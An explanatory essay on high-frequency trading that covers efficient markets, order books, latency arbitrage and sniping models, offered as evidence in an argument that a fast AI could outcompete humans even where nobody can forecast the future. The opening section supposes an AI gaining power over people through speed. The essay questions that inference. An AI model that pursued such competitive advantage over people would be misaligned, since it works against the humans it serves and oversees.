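# High-frequency trading as evidence that speed advantages survive unpredictable markets

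## What is the argument, and how does a modern market work?

High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading in which a firm uses its own money, holds each position only briefly and depends on reaction times of milliseconds or less. It grew out of the shift from human to electronic trading. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled the large majority of financial transactions (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021, *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*). Markets in shares, futures, government bonds and currencies are now almost entirely electronic, and trading firms compete to cut their latency, the delay between an event and the arrival of their response at the exchange. They pay for microwave links between cities and for colocation, the renting of space for their computers beside the exchange's own.

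HFT also serves as the evidence in an argument about foresight and speed, which runs as follows:

1. No trader can reliably forecast where prices will stand months from now.
2. Firms that react faster than their rivals nevertheless earn steady profits.
3. So a limit on foresight that binds everyone leaves a relative advantage, such as an advantage in speed, intact.
4. So a fast AI could beat slower humans even in a world that neither can predict.

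The first three steps are about markets, so trading records can support or count against them. The fourth step is an inference from markets to the rest of the world. Even a perfect account of HFT would not establish it, because it also requires that contests between an AI and people resemble contests on an exchange in the ways that matter.

The argument from high-frequency trading (HFT) is meant to answer a doubt about how far AI could outperform people. Weather forecasts become less accurate further ahead because forecasters have too few observations and small errors grow. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* considers whether predictions about human societies face a similar limit. If they do, even a superhuman intelligence might have only a limited edge over people. The paper then questions whether this really counts against a powerful AI, and HFT seems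 to give a concrete reason to question it too, because two rivals may be equally unable to predict next year while one can still act first today.

A trader profits from being first, so what matters is its relative latency, meaning its rank in speed among its rivals, rather than its speed in microseconds. Sandberg (2018) makes the general point in a discussion of how faster computation affects human values and society: "If everything speeded up equally, there would be no change."

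### Why prices should be hard to forecast

Suppose a share trades at $100 and everyone can see that it will be worth $110 next week. Anyone who buys at $100 stands to gain $10, so traders hurry to buy, owners refuse to sell at $100, and the price reaches roughly $110 today. According to Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, traders who see a sign of higher future values buy on it, and their buying raises the price until it fully reflects the sign. The forecast then offers no further profit. Only news that nobody has yet can move the price next week, and that news may be good or bad.

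In *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted 2015), the economist Paul Samuelson deduced from a fairly general model of price changes that the next change has no correlation with earlier ones. In the simplest version, the expected gain is zero, so the best forecast of tomorrow's price is today's price. Mathematicians call such a series a martingale. In a slightly more general version, the price grows by a constant average percentage per unit of time.

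Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, gave the idea the form in which economists still test it. He called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. To make that testable, write Φ for the information available now, and z for the return on a share over the next period minus the return that the market, using Φ, expects on a share of that risk. Efficiency then requires

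E(z | Φ) = 0,

which means that, given everything in Φ, the expected surplus is nil. A trading system is a rule that turns Φ into amounts to invest: a₁ in one share, a₂ in another, and so on. Its expected surplus is a₁E(z₁ | Φ) + a₂E(z₂ | Φ) + …, and since every term is zero the sum is zero, however ingenious the rule. A trader may still earn the ordinary reward for bearing risk. Nothing in Φ will bring in more than that on average.

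The strength of this claim depends on what Φ contains. In Fama's weak form, Φ contains only past prices. The semi-strong form includes all obviously public information, such as earnings announcements, and the strong form adds private information. Fama found no important evidence against the first two forms and limited evidence against the third. But he called the hypothesis an "extreme null hypothesis" that nobody should expect to be literally true.

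The theory supports the first step of the argument only over short periods. In *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, Sims argued that competition should make prices unforecastable over small units of time, but that tests confirming this do not justify assuming the same over the long term. A claim about months or years therefore needs separate evidence.

Price forecasts fail partly because other forecasters have already acted on what they know, whereas long-range weather forecasts would fail even if there were only one forecaster. A single trader with much better foresight than the rest could profit from it, at least until the others caught on. The market's "limit that binds everyone" therefore results partly from forecasters having roughly equal foresight, which the third step of the argument assumes without stating.

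The second step raises a more obvious puzzle. If public information is already in the price, nobody should earn a surplus by reacting to it, yet Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in contests of pure reaction speed in the world's share markets. Budish (2023), in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, treats such profits as a breach of the weak and semi-strong forms of efficiency. The example of the $100 share suggests where the breach occurs. The price does rise to $110, but whoever buys the first shares at $100 keeps the difference. Fama's equation describes prices after the adjustment and does not specify who profits from making it. That depends on the exchange's rules for matching orders.

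### One small order book

In older markets, a handful of large dealers published the prices at which they would buy and sell, and everyone else could only accept or refuse them. *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) reports that more than half of the world's markets now use a limit order book instead. This is the exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell, and any trader may add to it. The best prices in the book below come from an example by Gould and colleagues; the quantities are illustrative.

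| Shares that buyers want | Price | Shares that sellers offer |
|---:|:---:|:---|
| | $1.55 | 400 |
| | $1.54 | 200 |
| | $1.53 | 300 |
| 200 | $1.50 | |
| 100 | $1.49 | |
| 200 | $1.48 | |

The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, here $1.50. The ask is the lowest price any seller will accept, here $1.53. Someone who must sell at once gets the bid, and someone who must buy at once pays the ask. The difference between the two prices, 3 cents, is the bid-ask spread, and the mid price, $1.515, is halfway between them. The tick is the smallest permitted price step. It is one cent in this market, so nobody may offer $1.505.

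Suppose an investor wants 100 shares immediately and sends an order to buy at up to $1.53. An order like this, which trades on arrival, is a market order, while one that finds no match and stays in the book is a limit order. Two sellers are offering shares at $1.53: Alice, who posted 200, and Bob, who posted 100 a moment later. The investor buys from Alice. Most exchanges follow this rule of price-time priority, as *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) sets out: orders at the best price trade first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. Sellers at $1.54 wait behind both Alice and Bob, even if they posted hours earlier. Bob sells nothing until buyers have taken all of Alice's shares or she has withdrawn them.

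Bigger orders move the price. With the book as shown in the table, an order to buy 500 shares at up to $1.55 takes all 300 at $1.53 and then the 200 at $1.54, for an average of $1.534 a share. The ask is now $1.55 and the spread has widened to 5 cents. An order to sell 400 shares at no less than $1.50 sells 200 to the buyers at $1.50. No other buyer will pay that much, so the remaining 200 stay in the book as an offer to sell at $1.50. The bid falls to $1.49 and the ask to $1.50. The same order worked first as a market order and then as a limit order, which is why Gould and colleagues see no fundamental difference between the two.

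A patient buyer can post an order at $1.51 instead of paying the ask. Nobody will sell at that price yet, so the order waits, the bid rises to $1.51 and the spread narrows to 2 cents. By bidding one tick more, she has moved ahead of everyone at $1.50. She may get her shares 2 cents cheaper than the impatient investor did, or she may never get them. When the spread is already a single tick, buyers can't move ahead this way, because a bid one tick higher would match the ask and trade. They can then get a better place in the queue only by arriving earlier.

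Alice can also cancel her offer by sending the exchange another message, but the cancellation takes effect only when the exchange processes it. If a buyer's order arrives first, the sale stands and Alice receives a notice that she was too late.

Aquilina and colleagues describe what happens to these messages inside an exchange. Each one enters through a gateway, a computer that checks it and translates it for the rest of the system. Several gateways work in parallel, so a device called a sequencer merges their output into a single queue for each share. The matching engine, which keeps the order book, then processes the messages one at a time. Even if a million messages for the same share arrived at the same moment, it would have to put one first and one last. This rules out the ties that were possible on a trading floor, where two people shouting at once might have split a deal.

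### The investor, the market maker and the sniper

Economists who write about speed often describe three roles in a market. One is the investor, who trades for reasons of her own, such as having savings to place or a pension to pay. In the model Budish presents, investors arrive at random, want to buy or sell one unit, and have no special information about its value.

A market maker, or liquidity provider, offers both to buy and to sell a share, and earns the spread between the two prices. If Alice, a market maker, buys from one investor at $1.50 and sells to another at $1.53, she earns 3 cents a share without having to predict the price. Real spreads are far smaller. Three cents on a $1.515 share is about 200 basis points (hundredths of one per cent), while Aquilina and colleagues found that traders in the shares of 350 large London companies paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points.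 Alice also risks holding shares that fall in value, and she faces adverse selection, the loss from trading with someone who knows that her price is wrong.

A sniper trades against stale quotes, which are standing offers whose prices no longer reflect public information. If public news makes the share worth $1.60, Alice's offer to sell at $1.53 is stale, and a sniper will try to buy from her before she can cancel it. Sniping is the main form of latency arbitrage, which means profiting from public information by reacting first. When several traders try to hit or cancel the same stale quote at almost the same time, economists call it a race. The same company may post quotes in one share and snipe in another a moment later.

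### How fast is fast?

A millisecond is a thousandth of a second, a microsecond a millionth and a nanosecond a billionth. These units are easy to confuse without something familiar to compare them to.

| Event | Approximate duration |
|---|---|
| Interval between a company's quarterly earnings reports | 8 billion milliseconds |
| Blink of a human eye | 400 milliseconds |
| Signal from New York to Chicago and back, before 2010 | 16 milliseconds |
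| The same trip on a straighter cable of 2010 | 13 milliseconds |
| Winner's most common margin in a London race, 2015 | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Light crossing 30 centimetres | 1 nanosecond |

A blink lasts 40,000 to 80,000 times as long as those winning margins. At the timescales at the bottom of the table, even small differences in cable length matter. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) reports that exchanges that rent out space for colocation measure the cables carefully so that no firm's is a few feet shorter than another's.

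No person can react at these speeds. People write the programs, choose the markets and decide how much to risk in advance, and computers carry out the trades. A saving of 3 milliseconds also can't have much to do with how well a company is run. Budish points out that earnings reports come once every 8 billion milliseconds, and after the market has closed.

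## If nobody can forecast prices, what can a fast trader know?

The argument assumes that no trader can reliably forecast prices months ahead, which is roughly right. But share prices are nearly impossible to forecast over days and weeks, slightly easier over several years, and very easy over a few milliseconds. High-frequency traders trade over milliseconds. If they can forecast prices over that time, their profits are weaker evidence that speed advantages survive in unpredictable markets.

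### Years, months and days

In 1981 the economist Robert Shiller compared share prices with the dividends that companies went on to pay. Suppose a share's price P is the best available forecast of the value of its future dividends, and call the value they turn out to have P*. Then P* equals P plus a forecasting error. If anyone could have worked out the error from the price, the price wasn't the best forecast. So the error has no correlation with P, and

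Var(P*) = Var(P) + Var(error).

Prices should therefore vary less than the dividend values they forecast. Shiller found that they vary much more.

Swings that large are partly predictable. When prices are high relative to dividends, they tend to fall relative to dividends over the following years. Shiller and John Campbell later found a similar pattern when they compared prices with company earnings averaged over many years. This work helped Shiller win a share of the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, alongside Fama. The prize committee, which Budish quotes, concluded that prices are "very hard to predict over short time horizons" but that their longer movements can be forecast on average.

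Researchers dispute how well prices can be forecast. A century of prices contains only ten separate decades, so it provides only about ten independent tests of a ratio that seems to forecast ten-year returns. Aït-Sahalia, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *How and When are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?*, describe the evidence for predictability over medium and long horizons as small and difficult to pin down. The results depend on which shares, predictors and period a researcher chooses.

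Economists also disagree about what the pattern means. Investors may overreact and then correct themselves, or they may demand higher returns when holding shares feels riskier. If the second explanation is right, long-run forecasts are compatible with an efficient market. When investors become nervous, prices fall and the expected return rises, so low prices forecast high returns while the expected surplus in Fama's equation stays at zero.

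A trader who knows that the next decade will probably bring below-average returns still doesn't know where prices will be next spring, and has even less basis for predicting them over a single day. Budish cites a panel of economists who agreed unanimously that very few investors, if any, can consistently predict whether a given share will rise or fall on a given day.

### Two prices for the same thing

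The Nobel committee also called prices "next to impossible to predict in the short run". Budish says this is wrong because prices are "extremely easy to predict in the extremely short run". The two statements are compatible, since the committee meant days and weeks and Budish meant milliseconds.

His main example is a pair of securities that both track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is ES, a futures contract (an agreement to trade later at a price fixed now) that trades in Chicago. The other is SPY, a fund that holds the companies' shares and trades near New York. One way to measure how closely they move together is to divide the day into equal intervals and calculate the correlation between the percentage changes in their prices. A correlation of 1 means that the two changes are always in proportion, while a correlation of 0 means that changes in the same interval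 have no straight-line relationship.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) found in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the returns of S&P 500 futures and an exchange-traded fund tracking the same index were nearly perfectly correlated over intervals of a minute or more. The median correlation for 2011 was only 0.1016 at 10 milliseconds and 0.0080 at 1 millisecond.

A low correlation doesn't make anything predictable by itself, since two unrelated prices would show one too. The prediction comes from putting the long and short intervals together. Write xᵢ for the change in the future's price during millisecond i of some minute, and yⱼ for the change in the fund's price during millisecond j. Each price's change over the whole minute is the sum of 60,000 such changes (near enough, for moves this small), so the covariance between the two minute-long changes is

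Cov(Σxᵢ, Σyⱼ) = Σ Cov(xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ Cov(xᵢ, yⱼ), where i ≠ j in the last sum.

Because the correlation is near zero at 1 millisecond but near perfect over a minute, the same-millisecond terms contribute little to a large total. Almost all of that total must come from pairs of different milliseconds, so when one price changes, the other tends to follow.

Distance explains part of the low correlation. On the straighter cable of 2010, a signal took about 6.5 milliseconds to travel one way between Chicago and New York, and even at the speed of light the trip takes nearly 4. Nobody near New York can respond to a price change in Chicago within 1 millisecond, so the correlation at that interval would be close to zero even if every trader reacted instantly. At 10 milliseconds, news of a change early in the interval has time to arrive, but the correlation is still only about 0.1.

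Suppose the fund, measured in index points, normally stands 6 points above the future because of interest, dividends and similar factors. The future is at 1,118 and the fund at 1,124. Then the future jumps to 1,119 while the fund stays at 1,124, so the gap is only 5. A trader who sees this can be fairly sure that the gap will return to 6. The fund will probably rise to 1,125, though the future might fall back instead, and a trader who has bought the fund and sold the future gains in either case. She can predict the change in the gap without knowing whether the index will stand at 1,000 or 1,200 next month.

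This also exposes a gap in Fama's definition, which treats Φ, the information available now, as the same across the whole market. For about 4 milliseconds after a price changes in Chicago, nobody in New York can have the news. For a while after that, only traders with the fastest links have it. Anyone who has seen the future's price change can predict the fund's next move, but someone who has seen only the fund's own price may not be able to. Much of what looks like a forecast here is early news of a change that has already happened.

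Budish lists dozens of other pairs like ES and SPY, including gold futures and gold funds, crude oil futures and an oil fund, and currency futures and the currencies themselves. Sometimes a trader needs only one security. SPY trades on several exchanges, and its price on one can lag its price on another. Similarly, traders who are first to receive and interpret a public announcement, such as a Federal Reserve decision, can tell which way some prices are about to move.

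### Forecasts a few seconds ahead

A lagging price is easy to predict because the trader can see the price it is about to follow. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues asked a harder question, which was how much a trader could predict from a single share's own recent trading. They collected every trade and every change in the best quotes for 101 large American companies over 505 trading days in 2019 and 2020. From these they built 13 measures, such as trading volume and the balance between buying and selling. They calculated each measure over nine stretches of the recent past, the latest covering the last tenth of a second and the earliest reaching back about 25 seconds. They trained machine-learning programs on the resulting 117 predictors, using five days of data to forecast the next day's returns, and then repeated the process.

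The return that they forecast was the average price of all trades in the next few seconds, relative to the current mid price. They scored the forecasts by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts) ÷ (squared error of always guessing the average return).

An R² of 0% means the program did no better than guessing the average, and 100% means it was perfect. For the median share, R² was about 10% at 5 seconds and 4% at 30 seconds, and it was above zero for every share in the sample. The programs also predicted the direction of the price correctly about 64% of the time at 5 seconds, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Daily and monthly returns are far less predictable.

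The most useful predictors were simple. If recent trades had mostly been purchases, more purchases tended to follow and push the price up. The price also tended to rise when buyers in the order book wanted more shares than sellers were offering. In Alice's order book, buyers want 200 shares at the bid and sellers offer 300 at the ask, so the imbalance is (300 − 200) ÷ (300 + 200) = 0.2, which is weak evidence that the price will fall.

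These forecasts expire quickly. For Intel, which the paper uses as a typical share, returns more than about three minutes ahead were unpredictable, and the data went out of date much sooner. When the researchers made the program wait 10 milliseconds before its forecast period began, Intel's R² at 5 seconds fell from 14% to 2.5%. The *Supplemental Material for "How and When are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?"*, which accompanies a later version of the study, reports a similar result for the whole sample, with a delay of 100 milliseconds cutting the average R² from 12% to 2%.

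More sophisticated methods helped much less than fresher data. Random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and a linear method that discards weak predictors all scored about the same. Adding data from four closely related shares raised Intel's R² only from 18.07% to 18.30%. A trading firm with better data and more elaborate models could presumably do better, since the researchers used only widely available records and tuned their programs lightly. But in one test, a perfect signal of whether purchases or sales would dominate the next 5 seconds raised Intel's R² from 14% to 27%, which still left almost three quarters of the variation unexplained.

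One reason not to read these scores as profits is the way the study measures returns. If the next trade is a purchase, it takes place at the ask, half a spread above the mid price, and counts as a positive return even when neither quote has moved. A program can therefore score well just by predicting that purchases will follow purchases. I expect this matters most for low-priced shares, where a one-cent tick is large relative to the price, and those shares have the highest scores. Ford, at an average price of $8.10, had an R² of 48%. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues instead suggest that a larger tick makes each price change a bigger event and the order book easier to read. They also report that other definitions of the return give qualitatively similar results, so the measurement problem probably doesn't fully explain the high scores.

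The other reason is that the moves are small. According to the supplement, 5-second returns have a standard deviation of 2.3 basis points. With an R² of 10%, the forecasts have a standard deviation of about √0.10 × 2.3, or 0.7 basis points. At the sample's median share price of $106, even a one-cent spread is 0.9 basis points. A trader who buys at the ask and sells at the bid pays the whole spread, so a typical forecast wouldn't cover her cost, though she can wait for unusually strong ones. A market maker can also use the weaker forecasts, because she constantly has to decide whether to leave a quote standing or cancel it.

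Some predictability lasts longer than a few minutes, at least for the market as a whole. *Intraday Momentum* reports that the market's return in the first half hour of the day predicts its return in the last half hour, with an R² of 1.6%. Aleti, Bollerslev and Siggaard (2025), in *Intraday Market Return Predictability Culled from the Factor Zoo*, forecast the market's returns within the day from the earlier returns of many groups of shares. Most of the gains from trading on their forecasts came in periods of high economic uncertainty, which they take as a sign that new information enters prices gradually. Slower traders might be able to use patterns like these, although they are much weaker than the ones at 5 seconds.

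So fast traders do have some foresight. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues think it implausible that HFT firms could earn such large and consistent profits from speed alone, without some ability to predict orders or prices. If they are right, HFT is less clear evidence that speed is an advantage without foresight. Traders may all be equally unable to forecast next month's prices, but the fast firms can predict a few seconds ahead, which their slower rivals mostly can't do.

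### What old information costs

Speed would be useful even if these forecasts didn't exist, because a trader also needs to know what the price is now. Take a share whose price follows a random walk, so that no one can predict its next move, and give it an annual volatility of 20%. In a random walk, moves in separate periods are independent and their variances add up. The typical move (one standard deviation) therefore grows with the square root of time:

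typical move over time t = 20% × √(t ÷ 1 year).

With 252 trading days in a year, annual volatility of 20% implies a typical daily move of 20% ÷ √252, or about 1.26%. A New York trading day lasts 6.5 hours, or 23,400 seconds. If all the movement happens during trading hours, the typical move in one second is 1.26% ÷ √23,400, or about 0.8 basis points.

| Age of the trader's information | Typical error about the current price, in basis points |
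|---|---:|
| 1 trading day | 126 |
| 1 minute | 6.4 |
| 1 second | 0.8 |
| 250 milliseconds | 0.4 |
| 10 milliseconds | 0.08 |
| 10 microseconds | 0.003 |

A person takes roughly 250 milliseconds to react to a signal. With information that old, a trader's best guess is that the price hasn't changed, and that guess is typically wrong by 0.4 basis points. A computer with information 10 microseconds old is typically wrong by 0.003 basis points. Neither can predict whether the next move will be up or down, but the computer's estimate of the current price is about 160 times as accurate.

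In this example, the faster trader knows the current price more accurately, but her advantage almost disappears when both traders forecast next month's price. The typical move over a month is about 580 basis points, so both should expect an error of about that size. Being 250 milliseconds behind adds less than a thousandth of a basis point to the slower trader's error.

The random walk is only a rough model. Over 5 seconds it implies a standard deviation of 1.8 basis points, close to the 2.3 for the shares in Aït-Sahalia's sample. But it makes microseconds look almost worthless. On a $106 share with a one-cent spread, either quote is about half a basis point from the mid price, so an error of 0.003 basis points would never matter.

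Real prices move in jumps. A quote can't change by 0.003 basis points, because one tick on this share is about 0.9 basis points. One-tick moves would produce the same volatility if they came once every 1.3 seconds on average. The chance of a move in any given 10 microseconds would then be about 1 in 130,000. So information 10 microseconds old is almost always accurate, but when it is wrong, it is wrong by a whole cent.

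In the supplement, four fifths of 5-second returns lie within about 2.2 basis points of zero, but news can cause much bigger jumps. The distribution has a kurtosis of 97, compared with 3 for a bell curve (or 0 in another common convention). Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from rare, extreme values. Aleti and colleagues treat jumps as unpredictable in theory, and a fast trader gets no more warning of one than anyone else. The fast trader can only detect the jump sooner once it has happened, while other traders' quotes still show the old price.

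## How does being first turn into money?

One such jump came on 9 August 2011. At 1:51:39.590 p.m., the price of ES, the S&P 500 future that trades in Chicago, had just risen by about 2.5 index points, but SPY, the fund that trades near New York, had not yet moved. Budish and colleagues cite this as an example of latency arbitrage, because anyone quick enough could buy the fund at its old price and sell the future at its new one. The time and size of the jump are real, but the traders and exact quotes below are illustrative.

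### One snipe, message by message

The fund's share price is about a tenth of the index, so a one-point move in the index is worth 10 cents a share. The same move is worth $50 on one futures contract. A trader who owns 500 shares of the fund and has sold one contract therefore breaks even when both prices move together.

| | Future: bid and ask | Fund: bid and ask |
|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 1,118.00 and 1,118.25 | $112.41 and $112.42 |
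| Just after the jump | 1,120.50 and 1,120.75 | $112.41 and $112.42 |
| Once the fund has caught up | 1,120.50 and 1,120.75 | $112.66 and $112.67 |

Alice, a market maker, is offering 500 shares of the fund at $112.42. The price was reasonable when she posted it, but after the jump each share is worth 24.5 cents more than she is asking.

The Chicago exchange sends the new price to everyone who subscribes to its data feed, and trading firms with computers beside the exchange pass it on to their computers near New York. If the price left Chicago at .590 seconds, a firm using the straighter 2010 cable had it by about .5965, and a firm on the older route by about .598. A person watching a screen near New York couldn't have reacted before about .85.

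Each sniper's computer sends the New York exchange an immediate-or-cancel order to buy 500 shares at up to $112.42. The exchange cancels any part of the order that doesn't trade at once. Aquilina and colleagues found that more than 90% of attempts to snipe in London took this form, which leaves the losers with no standing order to manage. If Alice's computer also has a fast line to Chicago, it sends one message to cancel her offer and another to post new quotes at $112.66 and $112.67.

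The exchange processes these messages one at a time. If Alice's cancellation comes first, every sniper's order expires and nobody makes any money. If an order from Carol, one of the snipers, comes first, Carol buys all 500 shares. The other snipers' orders expire, and the exchange tells Alice that she was too late to cancel.

Carol also sells one future in Chicago at 1,120.50. A moment later the fund's price catches up, and she sells her shares at $112.66, gaining 24 cents a share, or $120 in total. She buys back the future at 1,120.75, losing a quarter of a point, or $12.50. She has made $107.50 before fees. Alice sold shares worth about $112.665 each for $112.42, so she has lost $122.50. The $15 difference is what Carol paid in spreads to close her position.

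Once Carol holds both, it doesn't matter to her where the index goes next, but she runs some risk between the two trades. If she sells the future before she knows whether she has the shares, she may be left with only half the position. If she waits for confirmation, the future's price may move before she sells.

Most races are over much smaller sums. *Data-driven measures of high-frequency trading* (2024) suggests a way to find the opportunities in ordinary price records. Under its rule, an upward opportunity occurs when the new mid price is more than one tick above the previous ask. The fund's new mid price of $112.665 easily passes this test, since the previous ask plus one cent is $112.43. After a smaller move, a sniper who bought at the old ask would gain little or nothing.

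Latency arbitrage doesn't require the head start that distance gives some traders in this example. If ten firms with identical computers in the same room received the news at the same instant, the firm whose message came first in the exchange's queue would get the whole profit. Budish and colleagues argue that continuous trading creates profits in this way from information that everyone receives at the same time. Luck may also help determine the winner. In about 4% of the London races that Aquilina and colleagues studied, a losing message had reached the outer edge of the exchange before the winning one, probably because one gateway took longer than another.

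### What a market maker does with speed

Alice wants to be fast for the same reason as Carol, since a cancellation that arrived in time would have saved her $122.50. In London, the six firms that won the most races tried to cancel in about 35% of the races that threatened their own quotes, compared with about 8% for everyone else. Aquilina and colleagues guess that even the fastest firms usually didn't try because, by the time a firm works out that its quote is stale, it has often already received notice of the trade.

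Last-moment cancellations also seem to save little in their data. For shares in the 100 largest London companies, successful cancellations in races were worth about 0.01 basis points, compared with an average spread of 3.27 basis points. But this leaves out some of the benefit of speed, because if Alice cancels so early that no sniper sends an order, the researchers have no race to count.

Speed also gets her a better place in the queue. When the jump in Chicago lifts the fund's price to its new level, nobody is yet offering shares at $112.67, so traders race to be first in line at that price. Suppose Alice gets there first with 500 shares and Bob arrives last, behind 5,000. Alice can sell to the next ordinary investor. Bob sells only after a burst of buying has cleared the 5,000 shares ahead of him, which often means that the price is about to rise again. Alice therefore gets more of the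 trades that earn the spread, while a larger share of Bob's trades are ones he will regret.

Alice can also use speed to reduce her inventory, the shares she has bought and not yet sold. Suppose an investor sells her 500 shares at $112.66. Until she finds a buyer, she loses money if the price falls. If the fund is as volatile as the share in the earlier random-walk example, its price typically moves about seven cents in a minute, compared with a spread of one cent. Speed lets Alice lower her quotes as soon as she has bought, which attracts buyers and discourages further sellers, or sell a future to offset the risk, though it can't make the next investor arrive sooner. The price is as likely to rise as to fall while she holds the shares, whereas a successful snipe always costs her money.

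These benefits are clearest when Alice becomes faster and nobody else does. Menkveld and Zoican (2014), in *Need for Speed?*, model an exchange that speeds up for every fast trader at once. Fast traders either make markets or act as "bandits", who only snipe. After news, a market maker and a bandit are equally likely to act first. Each can act once per interval, and a faster exchange has shorter intervals. Investors arrive no more often than before, so fewer arrive in each interval. Bandits then account for a larger share of the trades against a market maker's quotes, and she widens her spread to cover the losses.

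In this model, a market maker who already has a quote in the book has another advantage, because the news monitoring she pays for protects both her bid and her ask. If an investor has just bought the shares she was offering, her bid still stands and she is already paying to protect it. She can post a new offer at little extra cost, while a newcomer would have to pay for all the monitoring to protect that one offer. She can therefore charge the lowest price at which the newcomer would break even, and keep the difference between their costs. This situation becomes more common as the exchange speeds up, which widens the average spread further.

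Menkveld and Zoican tested the model on an upgrade to the Nasdaq OMX exchanges in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. On 8 February 2010, these exchanges cut their own delay from 2.5 milliseconds to 0.25 and introduced colocation. The adverse selection cost of fast market makers rose by 2.11 basis points from 0.39, and the spread they earned from traders, before those losses, rose by 32%. These results fit the model, but both changes came on the same day, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Other upgrades have had different results. Menkveld and Zoican cite a study by Riordan and Storkenmaier of a faster system at the German stock exchange, which found no detectable effect on spreads for most shares and narrower spreads for the smallest companies.

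### Public news and private information

Market makers were losing money to better-informed traders long before microwave links were built. Copeland and Galai (1983) pointed out that a quote is like an option, because it gives other traders the right, but not the obligation, to trade at a fixed price. The market maker gives this right away for free, and a trader who knows what the share is really worth will use it only when the market maker loses money on the trade.

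Glosten and Milgrom (1985) worked out what she should charge. Suppose a share is worth either $104 or $96, with equal probability. One trader in four knows which, and the other three are as likely to buy as to sell. If the share is worth $104, the informed trader always buys, so the chance that the next order is a purchase is 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8. If it is worth $96, the chance is 3/8. A purchase is therefore a hint that the share is worth more, and the fair price to charge a buyer is

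5/8 × $104 + 3/8 × $96 = $101.

By the same reasoning, she should pay a seller $99. She earns $1 from each of the three uninformed traders and loses $3 to the informed one, so on average she breaks even.

In Kyle's model, also from 1985, one insider hides among people who trade for other reasons. With a single round of trading, the insider's expected profit is V × U ÷ 2, where V is the standard deviation of the share's value and U is the standard deviation of the others' net purchases. With several rounds, the insider spreads the purchases out, because buying everything at once would reveal what the insider knows.

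A sniper can't wait like this. The insider is the only person with the information, so it keeps its value until the insider's own trading reveals it. Speed matters in latency arbitrage because every firm with a data feed has the same information as Carol, and it will be worthless to her as soon as another firm uses it or Alice cancels.

The two kinds of trade also affect the price differently. An insider's purchases can move the price towards a value that nobody else knew, but Carol's purchase only moves the fund's price to the level that Alice was about to quote anyway. Alice can't necessarily tell the difference at the time, because in both cases she has sold a share just before its price rose.

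### The prize when every firm is equally fast

Budish and colleagues built a model in which nobody has private information and all firms are equally fast. A share's value always equals some public signal, such as the price of a closely related future. The signal stays constant between jumps, which are equally likely to be up or down. Every firm sees a jump at the same instant. If several messages reach the exchange together, the exchange processes them in random order.

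The model uses five quantities:

- a is the number of investors who arrive each minute, each wanting to buy or sell one unit;
- r is the number of jumps each minute;
- J is the size of a jump, ignoring its direction;
- s is the bid-ask spread, so an investor pays s/2 more than the share is worth to buy it, or gets s/2 less for selling it;
- N is the number of fast firms, which stays fixed here.

One firm acts as the market maker and offers to buy or sell one unit. The other N − 1 firms wait to snipe. If the share is worth 100 and s/2 is 1, the market maker bids 99 and asks 101. A jump to 100.50 does her no harm, because nobody gains by paying 101. After a jump to 104, a sniper who pays 101 gains 3. In general, a snipe is worth J − s/2, and only jumps larger than s/2 are worth sniping. The average gain available from a jump, counting the small ones as zero, is

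L = Pr(J > s/2) × E(J − s/2 | J > s/2).

The first term is the chance that a jump is large enough, and the second is the average gain from the jumps that are.

After a large jump, the exchange receives N messages at once: one cancellation and N − 1 orders from snipers. Each has a 1/N chance of being processed first. The market maker escapes only if hers is first, so a sniper gets to her quote with probability (N − 1)/N. Her expected income per minute is

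a × s/2 − r × L × (N − 1)/N,

and each sniper's is

r × L × 1/N.

Any firm may choose either role, so the two must pay the same. Setting them equal and moving the market maker's losses to the other side gives

a × s/2 = r × L × [(N − 1)/N + 1/N] = r × L,

or, written out in full,

a × s/2 = r × Pr(J > s/2) × E(J − s/2 | J > s/2).

The number of firms no longer appears in the equation. The left-hand side is what investors pay through the spread, and the right-hand side is the total prize for being first.

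Suppose three investors arrive each minute and there is one jump a minute, always of size 4. The condition becomes 3 × s/2 = 4 − s/2, so half the spread is 1 and the total prize is 3 a minute. With six firms, the money moves as follows:

| Expected income per minute | Market maker | Each of five snipers | All six firms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From investors, through the spread | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| From snipes | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
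| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Competition keeps half the spread at 1. If it were 1.1, the market maker would expect to earn about 0.88 a minute and each sniper only 0.48, so a sniper could do better by offering investors a slightly narrower spread. If it were 0.9, the market maker would expect to earn about 0.12 and each sniper 0.52, so the market maker would do better by switching to sniping.

Alice faced the same odds with the informed trader. Three of every four potential trades earn her 1, the fourth costs her 3 if she loses the race, and half the spread is again 1. But here everyone has the same information and equipment. The fourth trader's gain comes entirely from the exchange's rule that one message must go first. If the exchange collected orders for a moment and cleared them together, as in a frequent batch auction, the snipers would have to compete on price.

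Now suppose the market maker is slow. All six fast firms try to snipe after each jump, and her cancellation always arrives too late. She still earns 3 a minute from investors, but she loses the full 3 to snipers instead of 2.5, which leaves her nothing to cover her other costs. The fast firms split that 3 and earn 0.5 each, as before. Being fast is also worth 0.5 a minute to a market maker, because a fast one cancels in time after one jump in six and avoids a loss of 3.

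Aquilina and colleagues added this slow market maker to the model because it seemed necessary to explain London's races. If every quote belonged to a fast firm that tried to protect it, each race would include at least one attempt to cancel. They counted an average of 3.07 attempts to trade and only 0.40 attempts to cancel in the first 500 microseconds of a race. The version with slow market makers fits these counts better than the original model, which fits them badly.

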